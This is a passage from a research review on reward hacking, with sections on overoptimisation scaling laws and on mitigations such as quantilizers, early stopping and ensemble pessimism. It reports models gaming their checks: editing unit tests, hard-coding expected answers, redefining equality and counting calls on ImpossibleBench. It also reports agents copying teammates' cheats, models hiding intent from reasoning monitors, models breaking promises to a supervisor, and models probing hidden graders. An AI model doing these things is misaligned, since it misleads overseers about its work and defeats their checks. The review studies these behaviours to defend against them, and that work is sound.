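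Direct alignment methods, which train a model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, follow the same curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Such training often makes answers too long, but correcting for length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

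Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of training data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the evaluator learns from M comparisons, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. If the KL divergence is at most K, they prove that

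gain in true reward ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The term with K holds because moving K nats away from the base distribution can raise a Gaussian's mean by at most √(2K) standard deviations. This matches the early rise in Gao's curves. The term with M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The best of that many Gaussian draws is only moderately above average.

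Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, evaluators of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M). The peak gold reward grew in line with √(ln M), which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the comparisons contained no noise. For the smallest evaluator, ln M fitted almost equally well, so the data support slow growth more firmly than this exact formula. If the gain were proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

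Their theory explains why the gain rises and levels off, but not why it then falls. The evaluator in their proof is the best possible estimate of U given the comparisons, and maximising such an estimate doesn't lower U on average. The gold reward can fall only if the evaluator is systematically wrong about the options the search reaches.

### Exploiting, seeking and investigating the score

A falling gold curve shows that a search exploited an error in the score, but not that the model wanted a high score or had any idea of an evaluator. Studies of newer systems also measure these things, and Gans's evaluator, E = 0.6U + 0.4s, illustrates how they differ.

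A model *exploits an error* if training leads it to produce output 3, whatever the reason. It *seeks the score* if it would switch to output 2 if it came to believe that the evaluator now preferred that output. It *investigates the evaluator* if it tries to find out how the score depends on s. For example, it might submit two equally good outputs with s at 0.2 and 1.0, see that their scores differ by 0.32, and work out that s has a weight of 0.4.

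A system can exploit an evaluator's errors, optimise for its score, or investigate the evaluator without doing the other two. A model may have learned a habit of skipping difficult tests, which exploits an error without optimising for reward. A model that optimises for the score does no harm while the score is accurate. A programmer who reads the tests to find out what a customer wants is investigating the evaluator for a good reason.

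### Passing tests that no honest program can pass

Exploitation is convenient to measure in programming because the evaluator is often a set of unit tests, short programs that check whether code gives the expected results. But when code passes, it can be hard to tell whether the model solved the problem or cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by changing the tests to contradict the written task. A test might expect 3 where the right answer is 2. The instructions are to follow the written task, so a model whose code passes must have violated them.

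GPT-5, then a leading model, passed 76% of these impossible tests on one set of realistic software repairs, but only 2.9% on a set of short algorithm problems. On a harder version of the repairs, where two tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. The models used four methods:

- editing the tests, which the instructions forbade
- writing code that recognises the tests' inputs and returns the expected answers
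- redefining what "equal" means, so that any comparison succeeds
- counting calls, so that the same input can give different results

Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

How often the models exploited the tests depended heavily on the instructions. On contradictory algorithm problems, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and report flawed tests instead of telling it to pass them all. Under the same strict prompt, o3's rate was still 33%. On the repairs, where the prompt was already strict, an explicit option to hand the task to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less. Much of this behaviour therefore depends on how the model interprets the task and whether it has an acceptable way to fail, rather than on a fixed tendency to seek a high score.

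The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that exploitation escalates as models become more capable, from padding answers with features that evaluators reward to altering the tests themselves. Zhong and colleagues' results only partly support this. More capable models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

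Models can also learn to exploit evaluators without being told to. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning in four kinds of environment with loopholes, including one where the models could tamper with the reward. It found that the models often learned to exploit the loopholes.

### How cheating spreads between agents

An agent can also learn about an exploit from its teammates. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on problems from ImpossibleBench, with 20,111 agent sessions. Most used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

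When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs and whether an automatic check had accepted each one. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in this record, 94% then cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Labelling the cheat as rejected helped, but many agents still cheated. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents both permission and a method. Rejection removes the permission, but the agents have still seen code that passes a test they couldn't pass honestly.

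Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On one problem, when honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat. Cheating can therefore spread widely from one agent, but whether it does depends on the task.

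Whether an agent copies an accepted cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid notes that another 2026 study found an earlier Claude model copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up. The habit carried over to new problems less reliably when a fresh agent took over. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent had only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

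### Penalising shortcuts that a model mentions

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to catch shortcuts. *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) found that a monitor reading this reasoning can detect cheating on programming tasks. But Vaid recounts that when the monitor became part of the training reward, strongly optimised models kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid their intent.

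The new reward also scored the written reasoning, and a model can improve that part of its score by saying less. This resembles the evaluator that leaves out a feature, because the score covered what the model wrote about its shortcuts better than it covered the shortcuts themselves. But leaving the reasoning out of the score doesn't fully prevent concealment. Vaid also cites a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, in which concealment arose even when the penalty applied only to a model's final actions, and the concealment carried over to new tasks.

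### Measuring whether a model wants the score

If the evaluator rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that seeks a high score and a model that shares the developers' aim behave identically. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing the model's beliefs about what the evaluator rewards. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which the model's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

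They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that prefers double quotation marks in code and a company leadership that prefers single ones. For the other copy, the preferences are swapped. If R is the share of programs with double quotation marks, the measure is

gap = R(grader prefers double, leadership single) − R(grader prefers single, leadership double)

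A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preferences over the second party's. The second party is needed because a model that learned only about the grader's preferences might infer that everyone else shared them. The main results express the rates as log-odds so that changes are still visible when a rate is near 0% or 100%.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please the grader, the leadership or the users. The method usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations.

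They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved from early to late in a single training run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and an invented European law. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, the gap changed little. The training had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader specifically, rather than to authority in general.

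Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

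The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents. It became more honest because the documents led it to believe that the grader rewarded honesty, even though they also described a leadership that wanted the task finished.

Training on exploits had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models that cheated by editing unit tests. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least gpt-oss-120b had learned something broader than how to edit tests.

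The evidence for growth during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents and training method many times before the results became reliable, so a small gap in a new model might mean only that the method had failed. A large gap doesn't show why a model follows the grader. The model may value reward for its own sake, or it may want to avoid being modified. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that training could favour.

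### When training favours reward-seeking

Van der Weij and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, predict that more varied training, for the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. For example, if 1,000 training steps are spread evenly over 100 environments, a habit that earns reward in only one environment can be reinforced in 10 steps, while working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 1,000. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a toy model, reaches the same conclusion and adds that enough variety can make up for a very low initial probability of reward-seeking.

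Some evidence suggests that such forecasts are possible. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics in which the log-odds of a behaviour change at a rate that depends on its reward advantage over the alternatives. With a learning constant fitted to a single run, the matching equation for reward predicted reward gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. The same constant and measurements from before reinforcement learning predicted whether training would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour.

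A behaviour that starts in one output in a thousand must gain 6.9 in log-odds to reach half of all outputs, and one that starts in one output in a million must gain 13.8. If both had the same constant advantage during reinforcement learning, the rarer one would take only twice as long. Best-of-n would need about a thousand times as many draws to find the rarer one. Rarity therefore gives much less protection against reinforcement learning than against best-of-n, provided the behaviour appears in training at all.

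### Whether hiding the evaluator protects it

Hiding an evaluator's workings helps against exploits that depend on its details, but it doesn't stop a search such as best-of-n from exploiting the evaluator's errors, because the search needs only the scores. For example, a model that has never seen a test can't hard-code the expected answer. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the success rate of cheating fell to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Giving the models read-only access restored their honest performance and prevented them from editing the tests, but left other ways of cheating available. The near-zero rate also overstates the protection from hiding tests, because it counts only successful cheating, and a model that tries to cheat on an impossible test it can't see is very unlikely to pass by luck.

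Capable models try to discover details of an evaluator that are hidden from them. Højmark and colleagues report that versions of o3 searched for the grader or read its code in up to a third of attempts on evaluations designed to tempt them. They also cite a June 2026 evaluation by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests. In August 2026, METR concluded that agents involved in a break-in during an OpenAI evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Every submission that returns a score reveals something about the evaluator, so an agent can learn more about a secret evaluator the more often it can submit.

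Hiding whether further checks exist may matter more than hiding the checks themselves. Vaid told some lone agents that a submission counts as accepted when it passes the visible tests, implying that nothing else would count, and 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents with an empty record who were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated. Both groups could run the visible tests. The comparison is imperfect because one group worked alone and the other in teams, but the lone agents in Vaid's first experiment also rarely cheated when they were not told this.

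The honesty results also support this, since the late version of o3 mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A reward-seeking model that suspects hidden checks has a reason to behave well. But this protection lasts only while the model is suspicious, and it doesn't cover errors that the hidden and visible checks share. A single accepted cheat in a shared record can also end it by showing every teammate what the checks miss.

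### A true objective that is itself a measurement

In the experiments on overoptimisation, the gold model G only stands in for the true objective. The full discrepancy has two parts:

E − U = (E − G) + (G − U)

The experiments measure the first part and assume that the second is zero. If the gold model and the evaluator both overrate long or confident answers, that shared error cancels out of E − G. For example, if a gold model had valued Gans's output 3 at 0.95 instead of 0.4, the measured best-of-n curve would have kept rising while true value fell after n = 4. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people actually want. A larger gold model, such as the one with 70 billion parameters, doesn't remove the problem unless its errors are smaller or less like the evaluator's.

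Studies of cheating have a firmer standard because they can define a violation exactly, but they also depend on measurements. Vaid counted a submission as a cheat when a program flagged it and a language model, without information about the experimental condition, also classified it as one. In the first experiment, 22% of the flagged submissions turned out not to be cheats, and Vaid then improved the program. Impossible tasks avoid most of this doubt. But honest work can never pass them, so GPT-5's 76% isn't an estimate of how often it cheated on ordinary tasks, where honest work is usually rewarded.

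On ordinary tasks, someone has to recognise cheating by reading the code, which is difficult even for a language model. In Zhong and colleagues' data, language models caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on algorithm problems but only 42% to 65% on software repairs. Reported rates of cheating in realistic work may therefore be far too low, and a model that appears to cheat less than its predecessor may only be harder to catch.

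## Limiting how hard the score is optimised

Developers who can't fix a flawed score or catch every exploit of it can still limit how hard they optimise it. In Gans's three-output example, best-of-n does well if it stops at four draws, but choosing that number requires knowing the true values. A practical limit has to rely on something developers are more likely to know, such as how much harm the base model does.

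### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which limits how hard the score is optimised. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal. A quantilizer sorts the options by score and picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

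With many draws, Sriraman and Block's rule of sampling from the top 1/M is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. For q = 0.5, the top half of Gans's distribution consists of output 3 (probability 0.02) and most of output 1 (probability 0.48). Sampling from this half gives an average true value of 0.04 × 0.4 + 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.88, compared with a peak of 0.844 for best-of-n.

Let c(y) ≥ 0 be any harm that option y does and the score leaves out. A quantilizer makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, so

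Σ π(y)c(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(y)c(y)

A 0.1-quantilizer can't make any output more than ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so it does at most ten times the expected harm, even if nobody has thought of that kind of harm. Because this limit applies to every output, it also works for heavy-tailed scores, unlike a KL penalty.

Taylor also shows that no other method with this protection achieves a higher average score. If a method made one option more than 1/q times as likely, the bound could fail, because all the harm might lie in that option. A quantilizer achieves the highest average score possible within this limit by giving the top-scoring options as much probability as the limit allows.

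To choose q, a developer can use k, the average amount by which the evaluator overrates options from the base distribution, counting underrated options as zero. The average true value of the top fraction q is at least its average score minus k/q. In Gans's example, the evaluator overrates only output 3, so k = 0.02 × 0.24 = 0.0048.

| q | Chance of output 3 | Guaranteed true value | Actual true value |
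|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.547 | 0.743 |
| 0.75 | 3% | 0.569 | 0.791 |
| 0.51 | 4% | 0.611 | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.576 | 0.800 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.532 | 0.700 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The guarantee and the actual value both peak at q = 0.51. The developer doesn't need to know k precisely, because any estimate between 0.0004 and about 0.07 leads to the same choice. A higher estimate leads the developer to choose q = 1, which means no selection at all. If the developer estimates k as zero, they will choose a q of 0.02 or less and get output 3 every time. That mistake is easy to make, because a sample of 50 outputs has a 36% chance of not including output 3.

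### Unsafe base distributions and long sequences

The bound only limits harm to a multiple of what the base distribution already causes. If the base model causes a disaster once in 1,000 outputs, a 0.01-quantilizer could cause one once in 10.

The bound also covers only harm, but the score may leave out benefits too. Carey (2019), in *When to Use Quantilization*, works out which guarantees hold under different assumptions about these hidden effects. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the hidden effects can only be harmful. If they can be good or bad without limit, only imitation has a guarantee. Suppose long chains of consequences give half of all ordinary actions a hidden effect of +1,000 and the other half −1,000. The effects cancel out for someone who imitates ordinary behaviour, but the top tenth of actions by score might all come from the bad half. If the harm has a known limit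 but the benefits have none, either imitating or maximising gives the best guarantee, depending on how large that limit is.

Carey lists conditions a task would have to meet for quantilizing to be worthwhile. It must be enough to do somewhat better than a human demonstrator, the score and the demonstrations together must contain everything important, and quantilizing must not make rare, large and unnoticed benefits rarer. Carey leaves open whether any important task meets these conditions.

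Long sequences of choices weaken the protection further. Suppose a disaster happens only if an agent makes one particular choice at each of 20 steps, and the base policy makes each of these choices half the time. The base policy causes the disaster about once in a million runs. An agent that applies a 0.5-quantilizer separately at each step could cause it every time, because the factor of two compounds to about a million. If the agent instead ranks whole plans and samples from the top half, it can at most double the risk, to about two in a million. Quantilizing each step separately is safe when the total harm is the sum of the harms at each step, but someone has to know that the harms add up this way.

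Kosoy's *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* shows that, despite the large number of possible plans, an efficient algorithm exists for quantilizing over whole plans in environments with finitely many states and actions, so doing this isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. Such an algorithm needs an explicit model of the environment, which the developers of a chatbot or a coding agent don't have.

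### Stopping the search early

Karwowski and colleagues limit optimisation by calculating when to stop training. Like Skalse and colleagues, they treat each policy as a point in the space of action frequencies and each reward function as a direction in that space. The points for all policies fill a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are policies that never randomise. With one prompt and three outputs, the polytope is a triangle with one output at each corner.

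A search for a high score starts inside the polytope and moves in E's direction. If the directions of E and U are less than 90 degrees apart, U rises too. When the search hits a face, it follows the face in the direction that still raises E fastest. This new direction is further from E's own, so moving along it may lower U. The search turns again at each new face, and E rises more slowly after every turn.

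Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to decide when to stop. Suppose U's direction is known to lie within an angle θ of E's. A step at an angle φ to E's direction is at most φ + θ away from U's direction, so it is certain to raise U if φ + θ is below 90 degrees. This is the same as requiring

gain in E per unit of distance > sin θ × the largest possible gain per unit of distance

The search should stop at the first step that fails this test. Later steps would fail it too, because the gain per unit of distance keeps falling. The policy where the search stops has the highest guaranteed true reward of all the policies along the route.

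The rule prevented every downturn in the simulated environments, but the average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

The loss can be large, as with the evaluator E that scored Gans's outputs at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and is at an angle of about 26 degrees to U. Starting from the base distribution, the search first removes output 3, which raises the true value from 0.743 to 0.751. Its next step would move probability from output 2 to output 1, at an angle of 79 degrees to E's direction. The search stops because 79 + 26 is more than 90, which means that another objective within 26 degrees of E could score output 2 above output 1. Continuing would have raised the true value to 0.9. With Gans's original evaluator, which is at 90 degrees to U, no step is certain to help, yet best-of-4 does help.

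If the true angle is larger than the θ the developer assumed, the result can be as bad as optimising without restraint. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of true reward, or from the amount of data the evaluator was trained on. The developer also needs the frequencies of states and actions, and estimating these for a large system takes a lot of resources and gives noisy results.

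Karwowski and colleagues also found that downturns were milder for agents that care less about distant rewards. Some later work limits the agent's planning horizon for this reason. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an agent that writes software tests and then code to pass them. If training rewards both steps together, the agent can score highly by writing easy tests. If the horizon never includes both steps, the agent has no incentive to do this. *MONA* (2025), which tests this method, acknowledges that the method guarantees nothing, because an agent can still find a long exploit by accident if the first part earns reward within the horizon. It argues that this is much less dangerous than searching for exploits.

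### Lowering the score where data are thin

Quantilizers and early stopping limit the search even where the evaluator is accurate, whereas pessimism lowers the evaluator's score only where that score is uncertain. The optimiser maximises E(y) − λα(y), where E(y) is the score for option y, α(y) measures the uncertainty about y, and λ sets the amount of caution. Huang and colleagues also call their chi-squared rule pessimism, but it constrains the whole distribution of answers rather than individual scores.

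The most common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes. They started from five separately pretrained language models that differed only in random seed, and made five reward models from each by fine-tuning with different seeds. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on summarisation and dialogue, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

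Eisenstein and colleagues then combined reward models in ensembles of five, taking the mean score, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. This gave better results than a single reward model, and worked best when the five came from different pretraining runs. The ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking. Models optimised for factual summaries made them too short, models optimised for summary quality made them too long, and chat assistants overused formulaic answer formats. All the reward models in the ensemble gave higher scores to outputs with these features.

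Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why more reward models don't solve this. Let each of J evaluators have an error made up of a shared part with variance S and an individual part with variance V. Then

variance of the average error = S + V/J

expected disagreement = V(J − 1)/J

Adding evaluators shrinks only the second term of the first equation. Disagreement doesn't depend on S, so the evaluators can agree closely on an answer that they all greatly overrate. No other analysis of the scores can reveal the shared error either. If every evaluator overrates long answers by the same amount, their scores are the same as if long answers really were that much better.

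For light-tailed errors, Afrin and Shihab prove that the best-scoring of K answers is overrated on average by at most √(2v ln K), ignoring any constant offset, where v measures the spread of the error in the evaluators' average score. Suppose each evaluator's error is Gaussian with a variance of 1, and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5. With K = 1,000, the limit is 3.7 for one evaluator, 2.9 for five and 2.6 for infinitely many, which is the same as for two evaluators with independent errors.

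Measuring the error that all the evaluators share requires outside evidence of quality, such as human judgements or exact checks. Afrin and Shihab show that errors in this evidence look exactly like the shared error. Two outside sources with unrelated errors solve this problem, because the errors in one don't match those in the other. An exact check and a language model are more likely to have unrelated errors than two similar language models.

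*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion about training. A large ensemble of reward models leads to the policy that developers want if the models are unbiased on average, but if they share a bias, it leads just as reliably to the policy that scores best on the biased average. In Gans's example, several reward models trained on the data that favoured the irrelevant feature s would all overrate output 3.

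Other recent work changes how developers combine the scores. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest estimate in an ensemble and trains on preferences without a separate reward model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over possible scores, and derives the amount of caution from one principle instead of a hand-picked formula. Neither change removes errors that all the estimates share.

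Yu, Wu and Block (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026) estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, and they subtract the size of its error from the score. The table gives best-of-512 accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter language model, followed by the peak accuracy at any n in brackets. They trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K problems.

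| Method of selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score alone | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
| Score minus penalty | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

Pessimism prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. But choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model's score did almost as well there, and better on the other two sets. The gains from pessimism therefore show mainly that typical answers were safer than the answers this reward model scored highest. This kind of pessimism would lower the score of Gans's output 3 because that output is rare, whether its true value was 0.4 or 0.95.

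Pessimism is also common in learning from a fixed dataset, where the agent can't try new actions. Conservative Q-learning, for example, lowers the estimated value of actions that the data don't cover. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that, in its experiments on reasoning models, conservative training on fixed data made reward hacking worse when training later continued on fresh outputs without this pessimism, and the models reached outputs unlike those in the data. Developers often expect such training to make the later stage safer, because they assume the model will stay close to familiar behaviour.

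### Redrawing until an option passes a test

Developers can also use an imperfect test without training on it. The forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* supposes that a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned AI, one whose goals match its developers', and that only 10% of the ideas work. The developer also has a test that passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones.

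If the developer trains a model with a random idea, tests it at the end, and starts again with another idea whenever it fails, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the first model to pass is aligned:

odds after passing = (10 : 90) × (90 : 10) = 1 : 1

The chance is therefore 50%, up from 10%. It doesn't matter how many models fail first, because each new model comes from the same distribution and faces the same test. About 18% of models pass, so the developer needs between five and six training runs on average.

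If the developer instead adds the test to the training objective, the calculation no longer applies. The post assumes that every misaligned model that fails is very similar to one that passes, so training can turn the failing model into the passing one without making it aligned. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance of alignment is likely to stay near 10%. The post compares using the test only as a check to looking for a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a sentence, and training on it to putting up a poster that offers a fortune to anyone who can translate it. The same problem arose in the experiment where models learned to hide their intentions from a monitor once its verdict counted towards their reward.

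If a developer redraws from Gans's outputs until one scores at least 0.6, only outputs 1 and 3 can pass. The average true value is then 0.88, the same as for a 0.51-quantilizer, however many draws it takes. If the developer raises the pass mark to 0.63, only output 3 can pass. Redrawing against a fixed pass mark doesn't change the average true value of the outputs that pass, but raising the pass mark may lower it.

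The calculation also assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently. A commenter on the post expects them to be correlated, because many ideas will work if alignment is easy and almost none will if it is hard. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who keeps going until a model passes will always end up with one, so the chance that it is aligned is still 10%. That chance is 50% if the first model passes, but 10% if the pass comes after one failure and about 1% if it comes after two. A developer who ignores the earlier failures will therefore be far too confident.

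The post acknowledges that filtering achieves little if alignment is rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, the chance that a passing model is aligned is still only 2%. Several independent tests would help more. Two tests as good as the one in the main example would raise the chance from 10% to 90%, but only 9% of models would pass both, so the developer would need about 11 runs on average to get one that does.

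Another commenter disagrees that developers should never train on a test, because doing so may make more models aligned even as it makes the test easier to pass. Suppose training raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% but made every model pass. The test would become useless, but one run would give the developer a 60% chance of an aligned model, which is better than the 50% chance from using the test to filter five or six runs. If the share rose only to 40%, filtering would be better. The post is right that a test loses its value as evidence when misaligned models can learn to pass it. But whether training on it is still worthwhile depends on how much the training improves the models, which the developer can't measure with the same test.

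In practice, developers use test results to decide what to try next, which is a mild form of training on the test. The post acknowledges this and argues that people overfit to held-out data much less than gradient-based training does. That is plausible when a developer tries a few dozen ideas, but less so when an automated search tries many thousands.

### The case for soft optimisation and its cost

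Gillen (2023), in *Soft Optimization Makes the Value Target Bigger*, argues that limiting how hard an agent optimises makes the evaluator easier to build. An agent that optimises without limit needs an accurate score for every option it could find, including strange and terrible ones, while an agent that stays near familiar behaviour needs an accurate score only there, plus some measure of how unreliable the score becomes elsewhere. That measure can be simple, such as one that grows with distance from the training data, even if human values are complicated. Developers could then give the agent one limited task without first writing down everything people care about.

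Gillen also wants to base q on evidence. Learning theory can give an upper limit on the average error of a learned goal under the base distribution. Multiplying this limit by 1/q gives a limit on the error after selection, apart from a constant that keeps the error measure positive. The agent then picks the policy with the best worst-case value among all goals consistent with that limit. The resulting policy is often a quantilizer, but it sometimes also excludes the highest scores because the estimates there are too uncertain. For long tasks, Gillen proposes choosing each step based on the earlier ones so that the whole plan stays within the limit. A commenter doubts that this can be done accurately for realistic plans.

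Theoretical limits on error tend to be far above the actual error. Gillen cites a limit of 16% for a program that recognises handwritten digits with an actual error of about 1.8%. A quantilizer that relied on such a limit would need a q about nine times larger than necessary. Held-out data give tighter estimates, but they miss rare errors, just as the sample of 50 outputs could miss output 3.

An agent might also get around the restraint by building another agent without it. According to MIRI's summary, a quantilizer would rarely do this if it is very unlikely under the base distribution. Gillen agrees that quantilizers can fail in this way, and suggests also penalising plans that gain much more power than expected.

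The main objection to all these methods is that they may rule out the best options. If true value and score were identical and Gaussian, an option six standard deviations above average would turn up about once in a billion draws. A quantilizer that regularly found such options would need a q of about one in a billion, and its harm could then be a billion times the base level. A discovery that no human would make also has almost no probability in a base distribution modelled on human behaviour.

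*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes the practical version of this objection, predicting that a general limit on optimisation would reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safety measure because it would weaken the agent's harmless planning as well as its dangerous planning. The paper favours shorter planning horizons, which don't affect short tasks. The objection is strongest for developers who want new scientific results and have competitors. It matters less when a modest improvement on human work is enough, or when one bad output would do more damage than many excellent ones could make up for.

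Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' Law gives some support to restraint, since even an evaluator with very little information can be useful if optimisation is weak enough. But Wang and colleagues point out that reducing optimisation pressure doesn't repair an unreliable score, so developers who want more from the agent still need a better evaluator. A commenter on Gillen's post worries that developers will loosen the limit instead. Each small increase in optimisation brings a gain and seems to do little extra damage, so they may notice only afterwards that they have gone too far. Gillen replies that a limit calculated from the evaluator's measured reliability should be less tempting to change than one chosen by hand. But such calculations are loose, and developers who know this can still justify changing the limit.

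## Aiming at the goal instead of at the score

A quantilizer still pursues the score, though less hard than a maximiser does. An agent could instead use the score only as evidence about which option is best, as a doctor uses a thermometer reading to judge a patient's health. How well this works depends on what the agent knows about the evaluator's errors.

### The score as evidence

Let H stand for everything an agent knows, including the scores, how people built the evaluator and how past choices turned out. The posterior mean of an option y is

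M(y) = 𝔼[U(y) | H]

which is the average of all the true values y might have, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. An expected-utility maximiser picks the action with the highest average true value, and the posterior means are all it needs to know about U. If action a leads to option y with probability P(y | a), and the agent's uncertainty about U is unrelated to which option results, then

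𝔼[U | a, H] = Σ P(y | a)·M(y)

Suppose an agent knows that Gans's outputs 1 and 2 are worth 0.9 and 0.6, and thinks output 3 is equally likely to be worth 0.4 or 0.95. The posterior mean of output 3 is 0.675, so the agent picks output 1. It would pick output 3 only if it were more than 91% sure of the higher value. Output 3's score of 0.64 affects the choice only if it changes how likely the agent thinks the higher value is.

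An agent that knows how the scores are produced can learn a lot from them. Gans's evaluator is E = 0.6U + 0.4s, where s is an irrelevant feature. An agent that knows this formula and can see s can solve for U. For output 3 it gets (0.64 − 0.4)/0.6 = 0.4, and for output 1 it gets (0.62 − 0.08)/0.6 = 0.9. It can therefore identify output 1 as the best, even though an unlimited search using the same scores would pick output 3, the worst.

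But an agent that doesn't know about s, and assumes the errors are independent noise of equal size, would shrink all three scores towards the average, as in the Gaussian regression formula. That wouldn't change their order, so it would pick output 3. Both agents treat the score as evidence, but only the one that models the errors correctly benefits.

If the agent's beliefs are correct, the optimizer's curse disappears. The choice ŷ depends only on H, so the average true value of ŷ given H is exactly M(ŷ). Considering more options can't lower the expected result, because the agent can ignore them.

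To decide whether to ask a question before choosing, the agent needs the whole range of possible true values for each option, not just the posterior mean. If someone could tell the agent whether output 3 is worth 0.4 or 0.95, it would end up with 0.9 half the time and 0.95 half the time, so the answer is worth 0.025. If output 3 were known to be worth 0.675, the mean would be the same but the answer would be worth nothing. The agent therefore has to treat "ask, then choose" as a separate plan and average that plan's value over the possible true values.

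### Inverse reward design

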